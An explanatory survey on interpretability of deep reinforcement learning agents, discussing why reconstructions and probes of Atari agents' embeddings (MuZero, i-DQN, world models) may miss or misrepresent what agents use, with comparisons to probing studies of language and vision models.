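
E[(x − c)²] = Var(x) + (E[x] − c)²

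where E[x] is the average value and Var(x) is the variance. The choice of c does not affect the variance, so the error is smallest when c = E[x].

Suppose the embedding narrows the ball's position to 20 equally likely places that don't overlap. A pixel in one of these places belongs to the ball in one image out of 20. Since the ball is 0.5 brighter than the background, the pixel's average brightness is 0.5/20 = 0.025 above the background. The best decoder therefore draws the ball in all 20 places at 5% of its real contrast, or about 6 grey levels out of 256.

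| What the decoder draws | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| No ball | 1.00 |
| A ball at 5% strength in all 20 places | 0.95 |
| A ball at full strength in one of the places, chosen at random | 1.90 |

Drawing a sharp ball at a guessed position is the worst option because a wrong guess is penalized twice, once for the missing ball and once for the false one. Drawing a faint smear reduces the error only slightly compared with drawing no ball, so training does little to make the decoder draw one.

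A ball may thus be missing because the embedding does not contain its position, or because the embedding contains it but the decoder has not learned to use it. The image can look the same in either case. Pellets in Ms. Pac-Man are even smaller, so an i-DQN image that shows no pellets is weak evidence that the agent ignores them.

### MuZero and the invisible ball

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024, revised 2025), Guei, Ju and colleagues attached a decoder to MuZero, an algorithm that plans using a learned model of the game. MuZero's encoder turns recent frames into a vector called the hidden state. A dynamics network takes a hidden state and an action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. A third network takes a hidden state and estimates how good the situation is and which actions look promising. Before each move, MuZero uses these networks to search through possible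 sequences of actions.

Unlike a Q-network, MuZero outputs action probabilities and one value for the whole situation instead of a Q-value for each action, and a search then chooses the action. But as de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) point out in *Visualizing MuZero Models*, MuZero learns to predict future values, not future frames. Its usual loss therefore has no term that preserves the picture, and the same is true of a Q-network's.

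Guei and colleagues added a reconstruction loss and trained the decoder together with the agent. For Atari, the encoder received the last eight frames, and the decoder reconstructed only the current one, in colour at 96 by 96 pixels. The scores are averages over the last 100 games of training.

| Game | Score with decoder | Score without decoder | Moving objects in the decoded frames |
|---|---|---|---|
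| Breakout | 358.9 | 383.2 | no ball |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 4,528.7 | 3,732.8 | none clear |
| Pong | 19.7 | 20.1 | a blurred ball |

In Breakout, the player loses a life whenever the ball gets past the paddle. MuZero must have reacted to the ball to get these scores. It drew its actions at random from the probabilities that its search produced, so a memorised sequence of moves would soon have failed. The search starts from the hidden state and receives nothing else from the screen, so the hidden state must have contained information about the ball that the reconstructed image did not show.

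The agent's features need not have encoded the ball's exact position. To keep the ball in play, it may be enough to encode roughly where the paddle should go. Many ball positions require the same paddle movement, so if the features encode only that movement, even a perfect decoder would draw the average over those positions, which could be too faint to see. The missing ball therefore doesn't prove that the decoder was badly trained.

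Guei and colleagues also varied the weight of the reconstruction loss in Breakout, with and without a consistency loss. The consistency loss pulls each predicted hidden state towards the one the encoder computes from the real frame.

| Reconstruction weight | Score without consistency loss | Score with consistency loss | Decoded images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 351 | 384 | mostly wrong |
| 15 | 351 | 382 | mostly wrong |
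| 25 | 331 | 359 | much better |
| 35 | 367 | 359 | much better |

The images changed a lot without a similar change in the scores. Guei and colleagues see no clear trend in the scores, which is a fair reading because they seem to have trained only one agent for each setting. With the consistency loss, the two heavier weights scored about 24 points lower on average than the two lighter ones, compared with a difference of only about 2 points without it. The i-DQN was far more sensitive, and making its reconstruction loss ten times heavier roughly halved its score.

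An agent whose reconstructions are mostly wrong can therefore play Breakout as well as one whose reconstructions are good. *UniZero* (2024), on a related planning agent, reports that a decoder loss made little difference in Pong, and takes this as a sign that the hidden states mainly encode what the task requires. That doesn't quite follow, because an agent could also encode plenty of useless detail without playing any worse.

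### Decoding predictions of the future

MuZero's hidden states can also represent situations that have not happened yet. Guei and colleagues applied the dynamics network up to 20 times in a row, decoded the results and compared them with the frames that actually followed. In the Atari games, the errors grew with each step and were worst for small and moving objects. Images decoded five steps ahead still broadly followed the course of the real game, but predictions made all the way from the first frame did not. MuZero predicts only five steps ahead in training, which may explain the difference.

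Reconstructions were much better for the board games Go and Gomoku (in which the first player to get five stones in a row wins). The stones were accurate in familiar positions and stayed fairly clear over a few predicted steps, but they were blurred after 20. Predictions from the start of a game also stayed close to how it actually went.

Guei and colleagues attribute the difference to the visual complexity of Atari, but object size probably contributes too. A stone takes up 1.2% of the 9 by 9 grid that the Go decoder draws, while the ball in the earlier example covers 0.06% of its frame. On the larger Gomoku board, where a stone takes up 0.4% of the grid, the decoder drew some blurred stones that were not there.

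A hidden state can contain what the agent needs even when its reconstruction is blurred. In Gomoku, MuZero's search sometimes continues past the end of the game, where no legal position exists. The boards decoded from these hidden states were blurred, but the value estimates still matched the game's result for about ten steps past its end, so the hidden states still encoded who had won.

Part of the blur may come from hidden states unlike those the decoder was trained on. De Vries and colleagues trained MuZero on a simple task in which a car has to get out of a valley. Even on a successful run, the predicted hidden states drifted into a region that the encoder's hidden states did not occupy. A decoder trained only on the encoder's hidden states would have had no examples from such a region. Guei and colleagues also trained their decoder on predicted states, but only up to five steps ahead.

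Some of the errors, however, arise outside the decoder. When Guei and colleagues ran the search with thousands of simulated moves, the agent's scores fell in Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, while its play in Go and Gomoku kept improving. The decoder plays no part in the search, so the hidden states or the estimates made from them must have become less reliable. MuZero used only 18 simulations per move when training on Atari games, so it depended little on distant predictions.

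### Looking for the ball with a probe

A probe could help settle whether the Breakout ball is missing from MuZero's hidden state or only from the reconstructed image. A researcher would record the hidden states over many games, train the probe to predict the ball's coordinates from them, and test it on new frames, with a constant guess and an untrained encoder as baselines. The coordinates can be read from the console's memory, as Anand and colleagues did.

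If the probe located the ball accurately, the features would contain its position and the decoder would have failed to reconstruct it. Guei and colleagues report no such test. Testing a version of their agent trained without a decoder would also be useful, because the reconstruction loss may have changed what the hidden state contains.

Anand and colleagues probed for small objects, mainly in encoders that had never learned to play. Their 22 games include 27 coordinates of small objects such as balls and missiles. The table gives average F1 scores on frames from random play. "Next-frame prediction" is a network trained to generate the next frame. ST-DIM, their own method, trains an encoder to recognise which patches of screen belong to consecutive frames.

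| Encoder | Small objects | Player's position | Score, clock and lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Untrained | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| VAE | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Next-frame prediction | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| ST-DIM | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Trained on the answers | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.91 |

The VAE's features were hardly better than a constant guess at locating small objects. The last row shows that an encoder of the same size can represent them far better, so the VAE's encoder was not too small. Anand and colleagues suggest the same explanation as the ball arithmetic, that a model of every pixel adds little to its error by ignoring a few of them. ST-DIM has to match each patch separately, so a ball that is negligible in the whole frame can still matter within its patch.

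When an encoder has been trained only to reconstruct the screen, a ball missing from the reconstruction may be missing from the features too. An agent trained on reward may keep the ball in its features because that information helps it earn reward, even if the decoder fails to draw the ball.

Like a decoder, a probe can miss information that an agent uses, as it did with the PPO agent that won every point in Pong. An untrained encoder can also pass on usable information about small objects even though a linear probe detects very little. One of Norton's agents with random convolutional layers scored 355 points in Breakout, compared with about 400 for an agent with trained layers. That score comes from a deterministic version of the game, but one such agent still scored 130 with sticky actions, so it must have been following the ball to some extent. The comparison is loose, because Norton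 trained the layer after the convolutions and Anand and colleagues did not.

The form of the probe matters as well. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed two world models, IRIS and DIAMOND, for the positions of objects in Breakout and Pong. IRIS compresses each frame into 16 symbols from a vocabulary of 512, and DIAMOND generates frames by diffusion. Zhang fitted both linear probes and small neural networks to 10,000 frames per game. These are the R² scores of the linear probes at the best layer for Breakout:

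| Quantity | IRIS | DIAMOND |
|---|---|---|
| Ball, horizontal | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Ball, vertical | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Paddle | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |

Both models scored at least 0.95 for the ball in Pong, which Zhang attributes to the simpler screen. In one of DIAMOND's later layers, the linear probe for the ball's horizontal position in Breakout scored −0.27, worse than a constant guess, while the neural network scored 0.91. A researcher who had tried only the linear probe would have concluded that the layer didn't encode that position.

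Zhang's baselines are less convincing. A linear probe on the raw pixels scored −1.31 for the ball's horizontal position, although the ball is visible in most frames. A linear model can roughly locate a bright spot on a fixed background by weighting each pixel by its coordinate, so this probe had probably overfitted its training frames. An untrained model's low scores, about −1.2 on every quantity, may have the same cause, so they are poor evidence that training made the features encode the ball.

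A successful probe shows that the ball's position is available to the agent, but not that the agent uses it. MuZero's Breakout score of 359 is evidence that it does, since an agent that ignored the ball could hardly have scored that high.

### When the agent needs the picture

MuZero does not use the decoded frames, so a decoder that leaves out the ball does not harm its play. Many other agents with world models depend much more on the decoder's output, either because they learn from generated frames or because a reconstruction loss shapes their features.

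*Drama* (2024) describes one such agent in two sizes. In Breakout, the small version often generated frames without the ball and played badly, while the larger version usually included the ball and scored better. In Pong, the small version reliably included the ball and played well. The images were a useful sign of the agent's skill here, although a larger model may play better for other reasons too.

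Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, tested the world models of five agents separately from the agents. They froze each model and had a separate Pong player, trained on the real game, act in the generated frames. In DreamerV3's frames the ball disappeared, and the other models made similar mistakes, such as losing a paddle or reversing the ball in mid-flight. Lu and colleagues then trained new agents entirely inside the frozen models, and these did far worse in the real game than the originals. The score fell from 19.7 to −9.6 for DIAMOND and from 18.7 to −21, the minimum, for STORM.

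The original agents may have coped with the errors because they had learned while their world models were still being corrected with new experience. Lu and colleagues tested this explanation by freezing the models partway through training and found only partial support for it.

To make the ball count for more, they added a second loss, the average squared error within the ball's own pixels:

Σ m(x − x̂)² / max(1, Σ m)

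Here x is a pixel's real value, x̂ is the predicted value, and m is 1 on the ball and 0 elsewhere. Leaving out the ball from the earlier example gives a loss of 0.25 under this formula, whatever the ball's size, but only 0.00014 under an average over the whole frame. With the extra loss added, new agents that learned from the generated frames scored 6 to 12 points higher in four of the five models. The score for STORM stayed at −21, apparently because its main fault was that it responded poorly to the player's actions. Lu and colleagues chose the weight of the extra loss by comparing these same scores, so the gains are probably somewhat inflated. All the agents still scored below zero on average, so drawing the ball better solved only part of the problem.

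A reconstruction loss can also harm an agent that does not learn from pictures directly. In *R2-Dreamer*, Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026) shrank the important objects in five simulated control tasks to a few pixels. In one task, the agent had to swing a ball a twelfth of its normal size into a cup. DreamerV3, which learns its features partly by reconstruction, did much worse on these tasks than a version that replaced the decoder with a loss on the features. But that version also beat other agents without decoders, so agents can lose small objects without reconstruction too.

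Pixel error is a poor guide to which omissions matter. In *Events, Not Pixels*, Liu and Tang (2026) had Atari world models predict 60 steps ahead and used a separate network to estimate rewards from the predicted frames. They then replaced a few predicted frames with real ones to see which errors had made the predicted return wrong. Replacing the frames around rewards and game endings removed a median of 70% of the error in the return, although those frames had looked no worse than the rest. Replacing the same number of frames with the largest pixel errors removed 15%, slightly less than replacing random frames.

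Liu and Tang also compared a network trained on squared error with a diffusion model trained on the same data. The squared-error network tends to average the possible futures, while the diffusion model generates one of them. The table gives the share of real rewards that could be read off the predicted frames at the right step.

| Game | Squared error | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 9% | 94% |
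| Pong | 35% | 77% |
| Breakout | 7% | 23% |
| Seaquest | 6% | 36% |

The diffusion model did better in all four games even though the other network had trained for almost four times as many updates. It still missed most of the rewards in Breakout and Seaquest, so sampling a sharp image instead of an average one does not guarantee that it will show the important details.

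## Can a reconstruction show something that the agent ignores?

A reconstruction can also correctly show a detail that does not affect what the agent does, such as, probably, the score at the bottom of the Ms. Pac-Man screen. This can happen because the decoder receives the whole embedding, while the Q-values may depend on only part of it. For the i-DQN, the number of actions and keys is enough to calculate a minimum size for the part of the embedding that cannot affect the Q-values.

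### Directions that cannot change a Q-value

Suppose embeddings had only three numbers, and an action had two keys, (2, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), whose values are 10 and 0. The embedding (1, 1, 0) has dot products of 2 and 1 with these keys, so the attention weights are 0.73 and 0.27, and the Q-value is 7.3.

If the embedding's third number changes from 0 to 5, the dot products become 7 and 6. A softmax depends only on the differences between its inputs, so the weights and the Q-value stay the same. If the encoder used the third number to record the score, a decoder could draw the score perfectly, but the score would not affect this action's Q-value.

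In the real network, changing the embedding by a vector d adds d·kᵢ to each dot product. An action's weights stay the same if all 20 of its dot products change by the same amount:

d·(kᵢ − k₂₀) = 0 for i = 1, …, 19

That is 19 conditions per action, or at most 9 × 19 = 171 for the nine actions in Ms. Pac-Man. The embedding has 256 dimensions, so at least 256 − 171 = 85 independent directions meet every condition. The embedding can move any distance along these directions without changing any attention weight. The exploration bonus uses the same weights, so the chosen action stays the same.

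The guarantee depends on the number of actions. With 13 actions there are up to 247 conditions, which leaves at least nine of the embedding's 256 dimensions free. With 14 actions there can be 266 conditions, so there may be no free dimensions.

An ordinary Q-network has more unused room. Its last layer computes Q(s, a) = wₐ·h + bₐ, where wₐ is one vector of weights per action. The ranking of nine actions depends on the differences between their Q-values, and therefore on at most eight directions, such as w₁ − w₉. If the last hidden layer has 512 units, at least 504 directions cannot affect which action ranks first. (Those units can't go below zero, which limits how far the network can move along some of these directions.)

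The figure of 171 is also generous to the i-DQN, because it covers all screens and changes of any size. For a small change on one screen, a Q-value responds only to the direction of its gradient:

Σᵢ wᵢ(vᵢ − Q)kᵢ

So the ranking of nine actions there also depends on at most eight directions. If one key has nearly all the weight, the gradient is close to zero, and the diversity loss pushes the network towards that state.

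### What training puts there

The Bellman, distributional and diversity losses depend on the embedding only through the attention weights, so they don't train it along the 85 free directions, but the reconstruction loss does. The information that the encoder learns to store along those directions therefore mainly helps the decoder. However, the keys change during training, so a direction that is free at the end may have affected the attention weights earlier.

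Without a reconstruction loss, nothing directly trains the free part of the embedding, so it would remain roughly a random mixture of the convolutional features. The random-encoder control suggests that a decoder can recover a good deal even from such a mixture.

A related problem is that the agent's behaviour doesn't determine what the images of its keys look like. Suppose someone added the same vector c to all 20 keys of an action. Every dot product would change by the same amount, h·c, so the softmax would cancel the change. The agent would play identically on every screen, but the decoder could draw all 20 images differently than before.

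During training, the gradients on an action's 20 keys always add up to zero, so plain gradient descent would leave the average key at its random starting value. Annasamy and Sycara used Adam, whose rescaled steps let the average drift, but no loss pushes it towards a particular value. So the differences between the images for one action are somewhat safer to interpret than what the images have in common.

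### Decodable but unnecessary

Much of the evidence that networks carry information their tasks don't require comes from research on language models. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version, every main verb in the training data was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They then trained a probe to identify the tense of other sentences from the network's features.

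For one type of network, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% when the network had trained on the same amount of ordinary data. Guessing would score 50%. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. With random starting vectors, the two scores fell but stayed close, at about 63% and 64%.

This result is not very surprising, because nothing in particular would make a network discard tense when it is trained only on past-tense sentences. An artificial task in the same study is closer to testing a detail that varies but is irrelevant. The networks had to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, and half the strings, chosen at random, also contained a "c". A probe detected the "c" with accuracy well above chance.

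Ravichander and colleagues also varied the size of the vector from 10 to 600 numbers. Smaller vectors kept less information about the "c" but worked just as well for the task.

### Removing information and watching the output

A researcher can test whether a network uses a property by deleting that property from the features and running the rest of the network on the result. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) did this with BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context.

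They trained a linear classifier to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, and removed the directions that the classifier relied on. For a single direction u of length 1, removal means replacing the features h with

h − (h·u)u

They repeated this until a new classifier could do little better than one that always gave the most common answer. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. BERT named the correct word about 94% of the time before any removal.

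| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common answer | Directions removed | Correct words after removal | Correct words after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 59% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83% | 59% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 94% | 86% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92% | 32% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
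| Part of speech, 45 types | 90% | 13% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical role | 76% | 11% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

The probe found phrase boundaries fairly well, but BERT did no worse when information about them was removed. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing a property hurt BERT's performance, though six is a small sample for a correlation.

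The result for phrase boundaries comes from tests in which BERT's input included the word it had to name. But when Elazar and colleagues hid that word, removing the boundaries lowered accuracy by about one percentage point more than random removal did. They also suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them by the last one. Similarly, a game agent's convolutional layers may use the ball's position to compute where the paddle should go, and the position could remain decodable from the embedding even though later layers no longer need it.

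The last two rows of the table have a different problem, which is that removing 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional features destroys nearly everything in them. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for the three grammatical properties at the bottom of the table. With the original method, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of them, so the test gave no evidence that BERT used either.

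They then tried a more precise method, which finds the directions from the average features of each class. For grammatical role, it removed only 41 directions, and accuracy fell from 94% to 79%. Removing 41 random directions left accuracy at 94%. BERT was therefore using the information, and the cruder method had hidden this by damaging too much else.

### Does a failure to decode prove anything?

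Elazar and colleagues argue that a network cannot use information that a probe cannot find. This would be true if the probe were a perfect decoder. Two screens with the same embedding have the same Q-values, so nothing that distinguishes the screens can affect the agent's choice at that step. With a perfect decoder, information would therefore have to be decodable for the agent to use it, but being decodable wouldn't mean it was used. Ravichander and colleagues similarly note that a negative probing result can be more informative than a positive one.

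Real decoders are not perfect, as the missing ball in MuZero's Breakout images shows. Image networks that count objects show a similar mismatch between what can be decoded and what affects the answer. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, swapped features between pairs of images and trained linear probes to read off the count. In the middle layers, features at the objects' locations strongly influenced the answer, although the probes could recover little from them. In the final layer, the probes worked well, but swapping those features had no effect.

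*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) gives an extreme example from Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes text and images. A single direction in one layer had a very strong effect on the model's output. Yet a probe restricted to that direction identified which of two tasks the model was doing with only 54% accuracy, while probes on random directions averaged 82.5%. Choosing the most decodable direction would have been a poor way to find the one with this strong effect.

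### Newer tests of decodability against use

In a small enough task, researchers know exactly what a correct solution requires. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small networks to close nested brackets in the right order. A probe could estimate how deeply nested each position was, with a correlation of 0.67 on the harder versions of the task. Removing the direction the probe used had no effect on the networks' accuracy.

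Blocking a single attention link, from a closing bracket to its partner, lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link lowered it by about one point. Other interventions showed that the depth and distance directions help determine where the attention goes, so the network did not ignore depth altogether. Removing a direction tests whether the network can do without it, not whether it takes part in the calculation.

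The closest test to reconstructed game screens is by Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Pixel Decodability Is Not a Compression Signal*. They studied two models that answer questions about photographs, Gemma-4-12B and InternVL3.5-8B. These models store a set of vectors for each image, and the researchers trained a decoder to turn the vectors back into pixels. They divided each image into 16 regions and measured two things for each region:

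- how well the decoder could reconstruct it, beyond what it achieved with the vectors' positions shuffled
- how much the probability of the correct answer fell when the model could no longer use that region's vectors

On 72 test images, after adjusting for texture, position and attention, the correlation between the two was −0.01 for Gemma and −0.05 for InternVL. Neither differed reliably from zero. Attention from the question's words to a region did predict the region's importance, but only weakly, with correlations of 0.11 and 0.12.

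The measure of importance is noisy. The two models' maps of important regions correlated at only 0.12 with each other on the same images and questions, so any other quantity is unlikely to correlate strongly with them. Importance may also be spread over several regions, in which case removing one does little harm. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues also removed half the regions at once. The table shows how far the log probability of the correct answer fell, so a lower number means less damage.

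| Regions removed | Gemma | InternVL |
|---|---|---|
| The 8 with the least attention | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| The 8 with the most decodable content | 3.20 | 2.95 |
| 8 at random | 3.04 | 3.53 |

Removing the most decodable regions did about as much damage as removing random ones. (The ranking in the middle row also adjusts for texture, position and attention.) With smaller pieces of the image, removing the most decodable half did less damage than removing a random half. The decoder also reconstructed the regions containing the answer somewhat worse than other regions. The questions were about text in the photographs, and a decoder trained on squared pixel error may have trouble with fine lettering, as it does with a small ball.

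These results are good evidence that a clear reconstruction doesn't show what a model relies on. They come from large pretrained models and one type of question, so the correlations themselves may not hold for a small Q-network.

Descriptions in words have a similar weakness. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2026) tested methods in which one language model describes another's internal features. A model that received only the original input text answered the test questions as well as these methods did. The descriptions also included facts that the describing model had learned and the model under study had not, much as an image decoder fills in a familiar background.

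A network's features can even contain useful information that the network itself doesn't use. In *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) studied robot controllers trained only to imitate demonstrations. A linear probe on the features of one controller, Pi0.5, predicted how close an attempt was to success with an R² of 0.74, compared with 0.56 for a random projection. They used such a probe to help choose among 16 possible action sequences, and the success rate on one task rose from 27% to 44%.

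This shows that an outside program can benefit from the information, but not that the controller was already using it. The outside program also tried each sequence in a simulator and prioritized any that succeeded, so the improvement did not come from the probe alone.

### The same image from very different features

Features can also change a great deal without changing the image. The correlation distance of 0.7 at which Onoo and colleagues could still invert the lower layers of VGG19 leaves a correlation of only 0.3 with the original features. If the noise is independent of the features, it must have about ten times their variance:

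1/0.3² − 1 ≈ 10.1

Recovery was also accurate in the lower to middle layers of DINOv2 and the lower layers of CLIP, two newer image encoders. In the later layers of VGG19, the tolerance was larger for photographs that the network classified correctly than for those it misclassified. For images of pure noise, the tolerance was zero throughout.

Onoo and colleagues attribute much of this tolerance to redundancy. In their example, 100 artificial neurons all encode the same number, so errors in individual neurons largely cancel out. Their main experiments do not test whether the shifted features would change VGG19's classification.

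If noise were spread evenly over the i-DQN's embedding, up to 171/256 of its variance (about two thirds) would lie in directions that can affect the Q-values. Noise as strong as in the VGG19 experiment would very probably change some of the agent's actions. If the reconstructed image stayed the same, it could not explain those changes.

### Separating the two parts of an embedding

For the i-DQN, there is a simple way to keep the 85 free directions out of the picture. Put the 171 differences between keys into a matrix D, one per row, and compute

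P = D⁺D

where D⁺ is the pseudoinverse of D, a form of inverse that also exists for matrices that are not square. Multiplying an embedding by P keeps the part that can affect the attention weights and discards the rest. The vectors h and Ph therefore have exactly the same Q-values.

A researcher could freeze the agent and train one new decoder on Ph and another on the discarded part, h − Ph. The original decoder wouldn't work here because it was never trained on such vectors. If the score appeared only in images from the discarded part, the agent could not be responding to it through the embedding. If it appeared in both sets of images, Ph would also contain the score, and the test would not show whether the agent responds to it.

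For an ordinary Q-network with nine actions, the decoder could receive just the eight differences between Q-values. It would draw the average of all screens with the same differences, so most of the picture would be blurred.

A detail that survives this restriction may still have no effect on the agent, because a decoder also draws whatever usually accompanies the information it receives. In Ms. Pac-Man, the ghosts turn blue when the player eats a power pellet, so the decoder could draw blue ghosts even if the Q-values depended only on the missing pellet.

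Removing a direction from the embedding tests its effect on actions more directly. A researcher could train a probe to detect whether the ghosts are blue, then set the embedding's component along the probe's direction to its average value on every frame. Using the average rather than zero keeps the altered embeddings closer to those the network normally produces. If this changed the agent's actions and Q-values more than doing the same to random directions, that would show the network depends on something along the probe's direction.

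Editing the embedding to change the colour of the ghosts might alter the agent's behaviour only because the edit also changes the information about the missing pellet, if the two share a direction. Changing the game itself can separate them. If the edit doesn't alter the behaviour, the test is also inconclusive, because the embedding could hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

Annasamy and Sycara report neither a restricted decoder nor a removal test for the i-DQN. Norton ran a simpler removal test on Pong agents, in which switching off one to three units lowered the score to the minimum. This showed that the agents needed those units, but not what information the units carried. A removal test based on a probe would start from a named detail, such as the height of the ball, so it could check a claim that someone had made from an image.

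## Do images generated from the agent's output explain more?

A decoder draws whatever it can recover from an embedding, whether or not the agent uses it. Other methods start from a possible output of the agent, such as a high Q-value or a different action, and search for a screen that produces it. The image then also depends on the layers after the embedding, so in principle it should leave out whatever the agent ignores. But most of these methods need a second network to make the image look like the game, and that network adds details of its own.

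### Searching over pixels

The most direct method is activation maximisation, which alters pixels to raise a chosen output. It works well on photograph classifiers. Rupprecht and colleagues tried it on a deep Q-network with the usual ways of keeping an image natural, including blurring, penalties on sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, and random shifts, rotations and cropping. The resulting images still looked nothing like the game.

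If a Q-value were just a weighted sum of the pixels, the search would turn every pixel with a positive weight white and every pixel with a negative weight black. This would produce a pattern of specks with a higher Q-value than any real frame. A trained network is more complicated, but it has learned only from frames of the game, so it can still give a strange image a very high Q-value. Rupprecht and colleagues also suggest that an agent's features are too simple to build a whole frame from.

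The choice of output also matters. *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* compares a deep Q-network with Rainbow in Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine. The images generated from the deep Q-network's Q-values were not interpretable. Rainbow predicts the probabilities of different returns, and the image for its lowest return seemed to show the submarine's position and the seabed. The i-DQN also predicts such probabilities, so its attention weights might be better targets than its Q-values, but the evidence for this is one example from one network.

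### Varied levels and readable features

In 2020, researchers had the same trouble with a PPO agent that had played CoinRun, the platform game with computer-generated levels, for about two billion steps. Beyond the first layer, activation maximisation produced only featureless clouds of colour. They changed the search in several ways, and retrained the agent with randomly drawn objects and with noise added to the screen, but the images did not improve. They attributed this to how little visual skill CoinRun takes. An agent can recognise a coin from a small arrangement of pixels, which works in the game but gives unpredictable results on the odd images that a search passes through.

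They had more success with real frames. For each of the main activity patterns in the third convolutional layer, they found the patches of screen that produced it most strongly. Some patterns responded to coins, others to buzzsaws or to enemies moving left. To check that the buzzsaw pattern was labelled correctly, they edited the weights so that the next layer no longer received it. Buzzsaws then ended 12.8% of the agent's attempts, up from 0.4%, while its other failures hardly changed.

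Finding such patterns depended on training the agent on many different levels. When an agent had trained on only 100 levels, two raters judged about 20% of its features interpretable on average, compared with about 84% for 100,000 levels. The share of unseen levels that the agents completed rose from 63% to 99%. The researchers proposed that an agent trained on few levels can memorise them, and so does not need features that represent objects in general, but they regarded this as far from proven. The ratings were subjective, and agents trained on 300 or 1,000 levels had even fewer interpretable features than those trained on 100.

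If the proposal is right, the i-DQN trained under unfavourable conditions, because it played the same maze each time and probably saw only a few openings. More variety might have made its features easier to label from real frames, but would not necessarily have helped activation maximisation, which failed even on the CoinRun agent with the most varied training.

### Searching within a generator

Rupprecht and colleagues restricted the search to images that a generator can draw. They used their variational autoencoder, whose training had partly aimed to preserve the agent's outputs. Its decoder g turns a code of 100 numbers into a frame. With both networks frozen, the search adjusts x, the mean and spread from which the code comes, to minimise

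E(x) = T(A(g(x))) + αR(x)

A gives the agent's outputs for the generated frame, and T is a target the user chooses. R penalises codes unlike those the generator was built to handle, and α sets the weight of this penalty.

To find screens on which the agent values moving left, T is simply −Q(left). To find dangerous screens, the search needs a smooth version of the highest Q-value:

M(q) = Σᵢ qᵢ exp(βqᵢ) / Σᵢ exp(βqᵢ)

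For two actions with Q-values of 1 and 3, M is 2.76 when β is 1, and 2.9999 when β is 5. Minimising M produces screens on which even the best action has a low Q-value. Another target finds critical moments by widening the gap between the Q-values of the best and worst actions.

In Seaquest, the submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out. Rupprecht and colleagues generated images that maximised the Q-value of each action in turn. Many of the images showed very little oxygen, whichever action was being maximised, although going up is the only sensible move when oxygen is that low. They inferred that the agent had not learned to surface. When they ran the agent, it died mainly of suffocation, not collisions.

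Rupprecht and colleagues made a similar prediction about a driving-simulator agent trained among pedestrians who crossed the road carefully. Images of screens with low expected reward contained cars, traffic lights and junctions, but never a person about to be hit, so they suspected that the agent did not recognise this danger. When they moved the agent to a version where pedestrians looked at their phones while crossing, it ran the pedestrians over.

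Both predictions were correct, but the images may not have revealed what the agent had learned. The generator trains on frames from the agent's experience. If pedestrians were careful, those frames would rarely show anyone in front of the car, so the generator could hardly have drawn a near-collision even for an agent that had learned to avoid one. Low oxygen might likewise be common in the images because it was common in the training frames. Images from random codes would be a useful control because they would show what the generator draws without the agent's influence.

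The generator can produce convincing frames without a competent agent. For example, it generated reasonable images of Montezuma's Revenge for a deep Q-network that had not learned to play the game meaningfully. It also did more than copy its training data, since its driving images differed from the nearest training frame in 25% of pixels on average, though the simulator might not be able to produce these new images.

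### A frame in which the agent would act differently

A *counterfactual state* is a frame that differs as little as possible from a real one but makes the agent choose another action. It addresses why the agent made one move instead of another on a particular screen, which a plain reconstruction leaves open. *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Neal et al., 2019) introduced a way to generate such frames, and *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna et al., 2021) tested it more thoroughly.

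Their agents learned with A3C. Each turns the screen s into an embedding z of 256 numbers, and its last layer converts z into action probabilities π(z). Around the frozen agent, Olson and colleagues trained four components:

- An encoder, separate from the agent's, compresses the current frame to 16 numbers, E(s).
- A discriminator tries to predict the action probabilities from E(s). The encoder trains to defeat it, so E(s) loses the information that predicts the agent's action.
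- A generator redraws the frame from E(s) and π(z). It has to infer the missing information from the probabilities.
- A Wasserstein autoencoder compresses z to a code w of 128 numbers and turns w back into an embedding. Its training arranges the codes so that small moves between them still give plausible embeddings.

To see what would make the agent take action a′, a search starts from the frame's own code w₀ and minimises

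‖w − w₀‖² + log(1 − p(a′))

where p(a′) is the probability of a′ after w has been turned back into an embedding. The first term keeps the change small, and the second rewards a higher probability. Raising p(a′) from 10% to 90% lowers the second term by about 2.2, which is worth a squared distance of up to 2.2. All codes have length 1, so the squared distance can't exceed 4.

The generator then produces a new frame from the old E(s) and the new action probabilities. In Q\*bert, where the player changes the colour of squares by hopping on them, one such frame suggested that the agent would have gone up-left if the square to its upper right had already been yellow.

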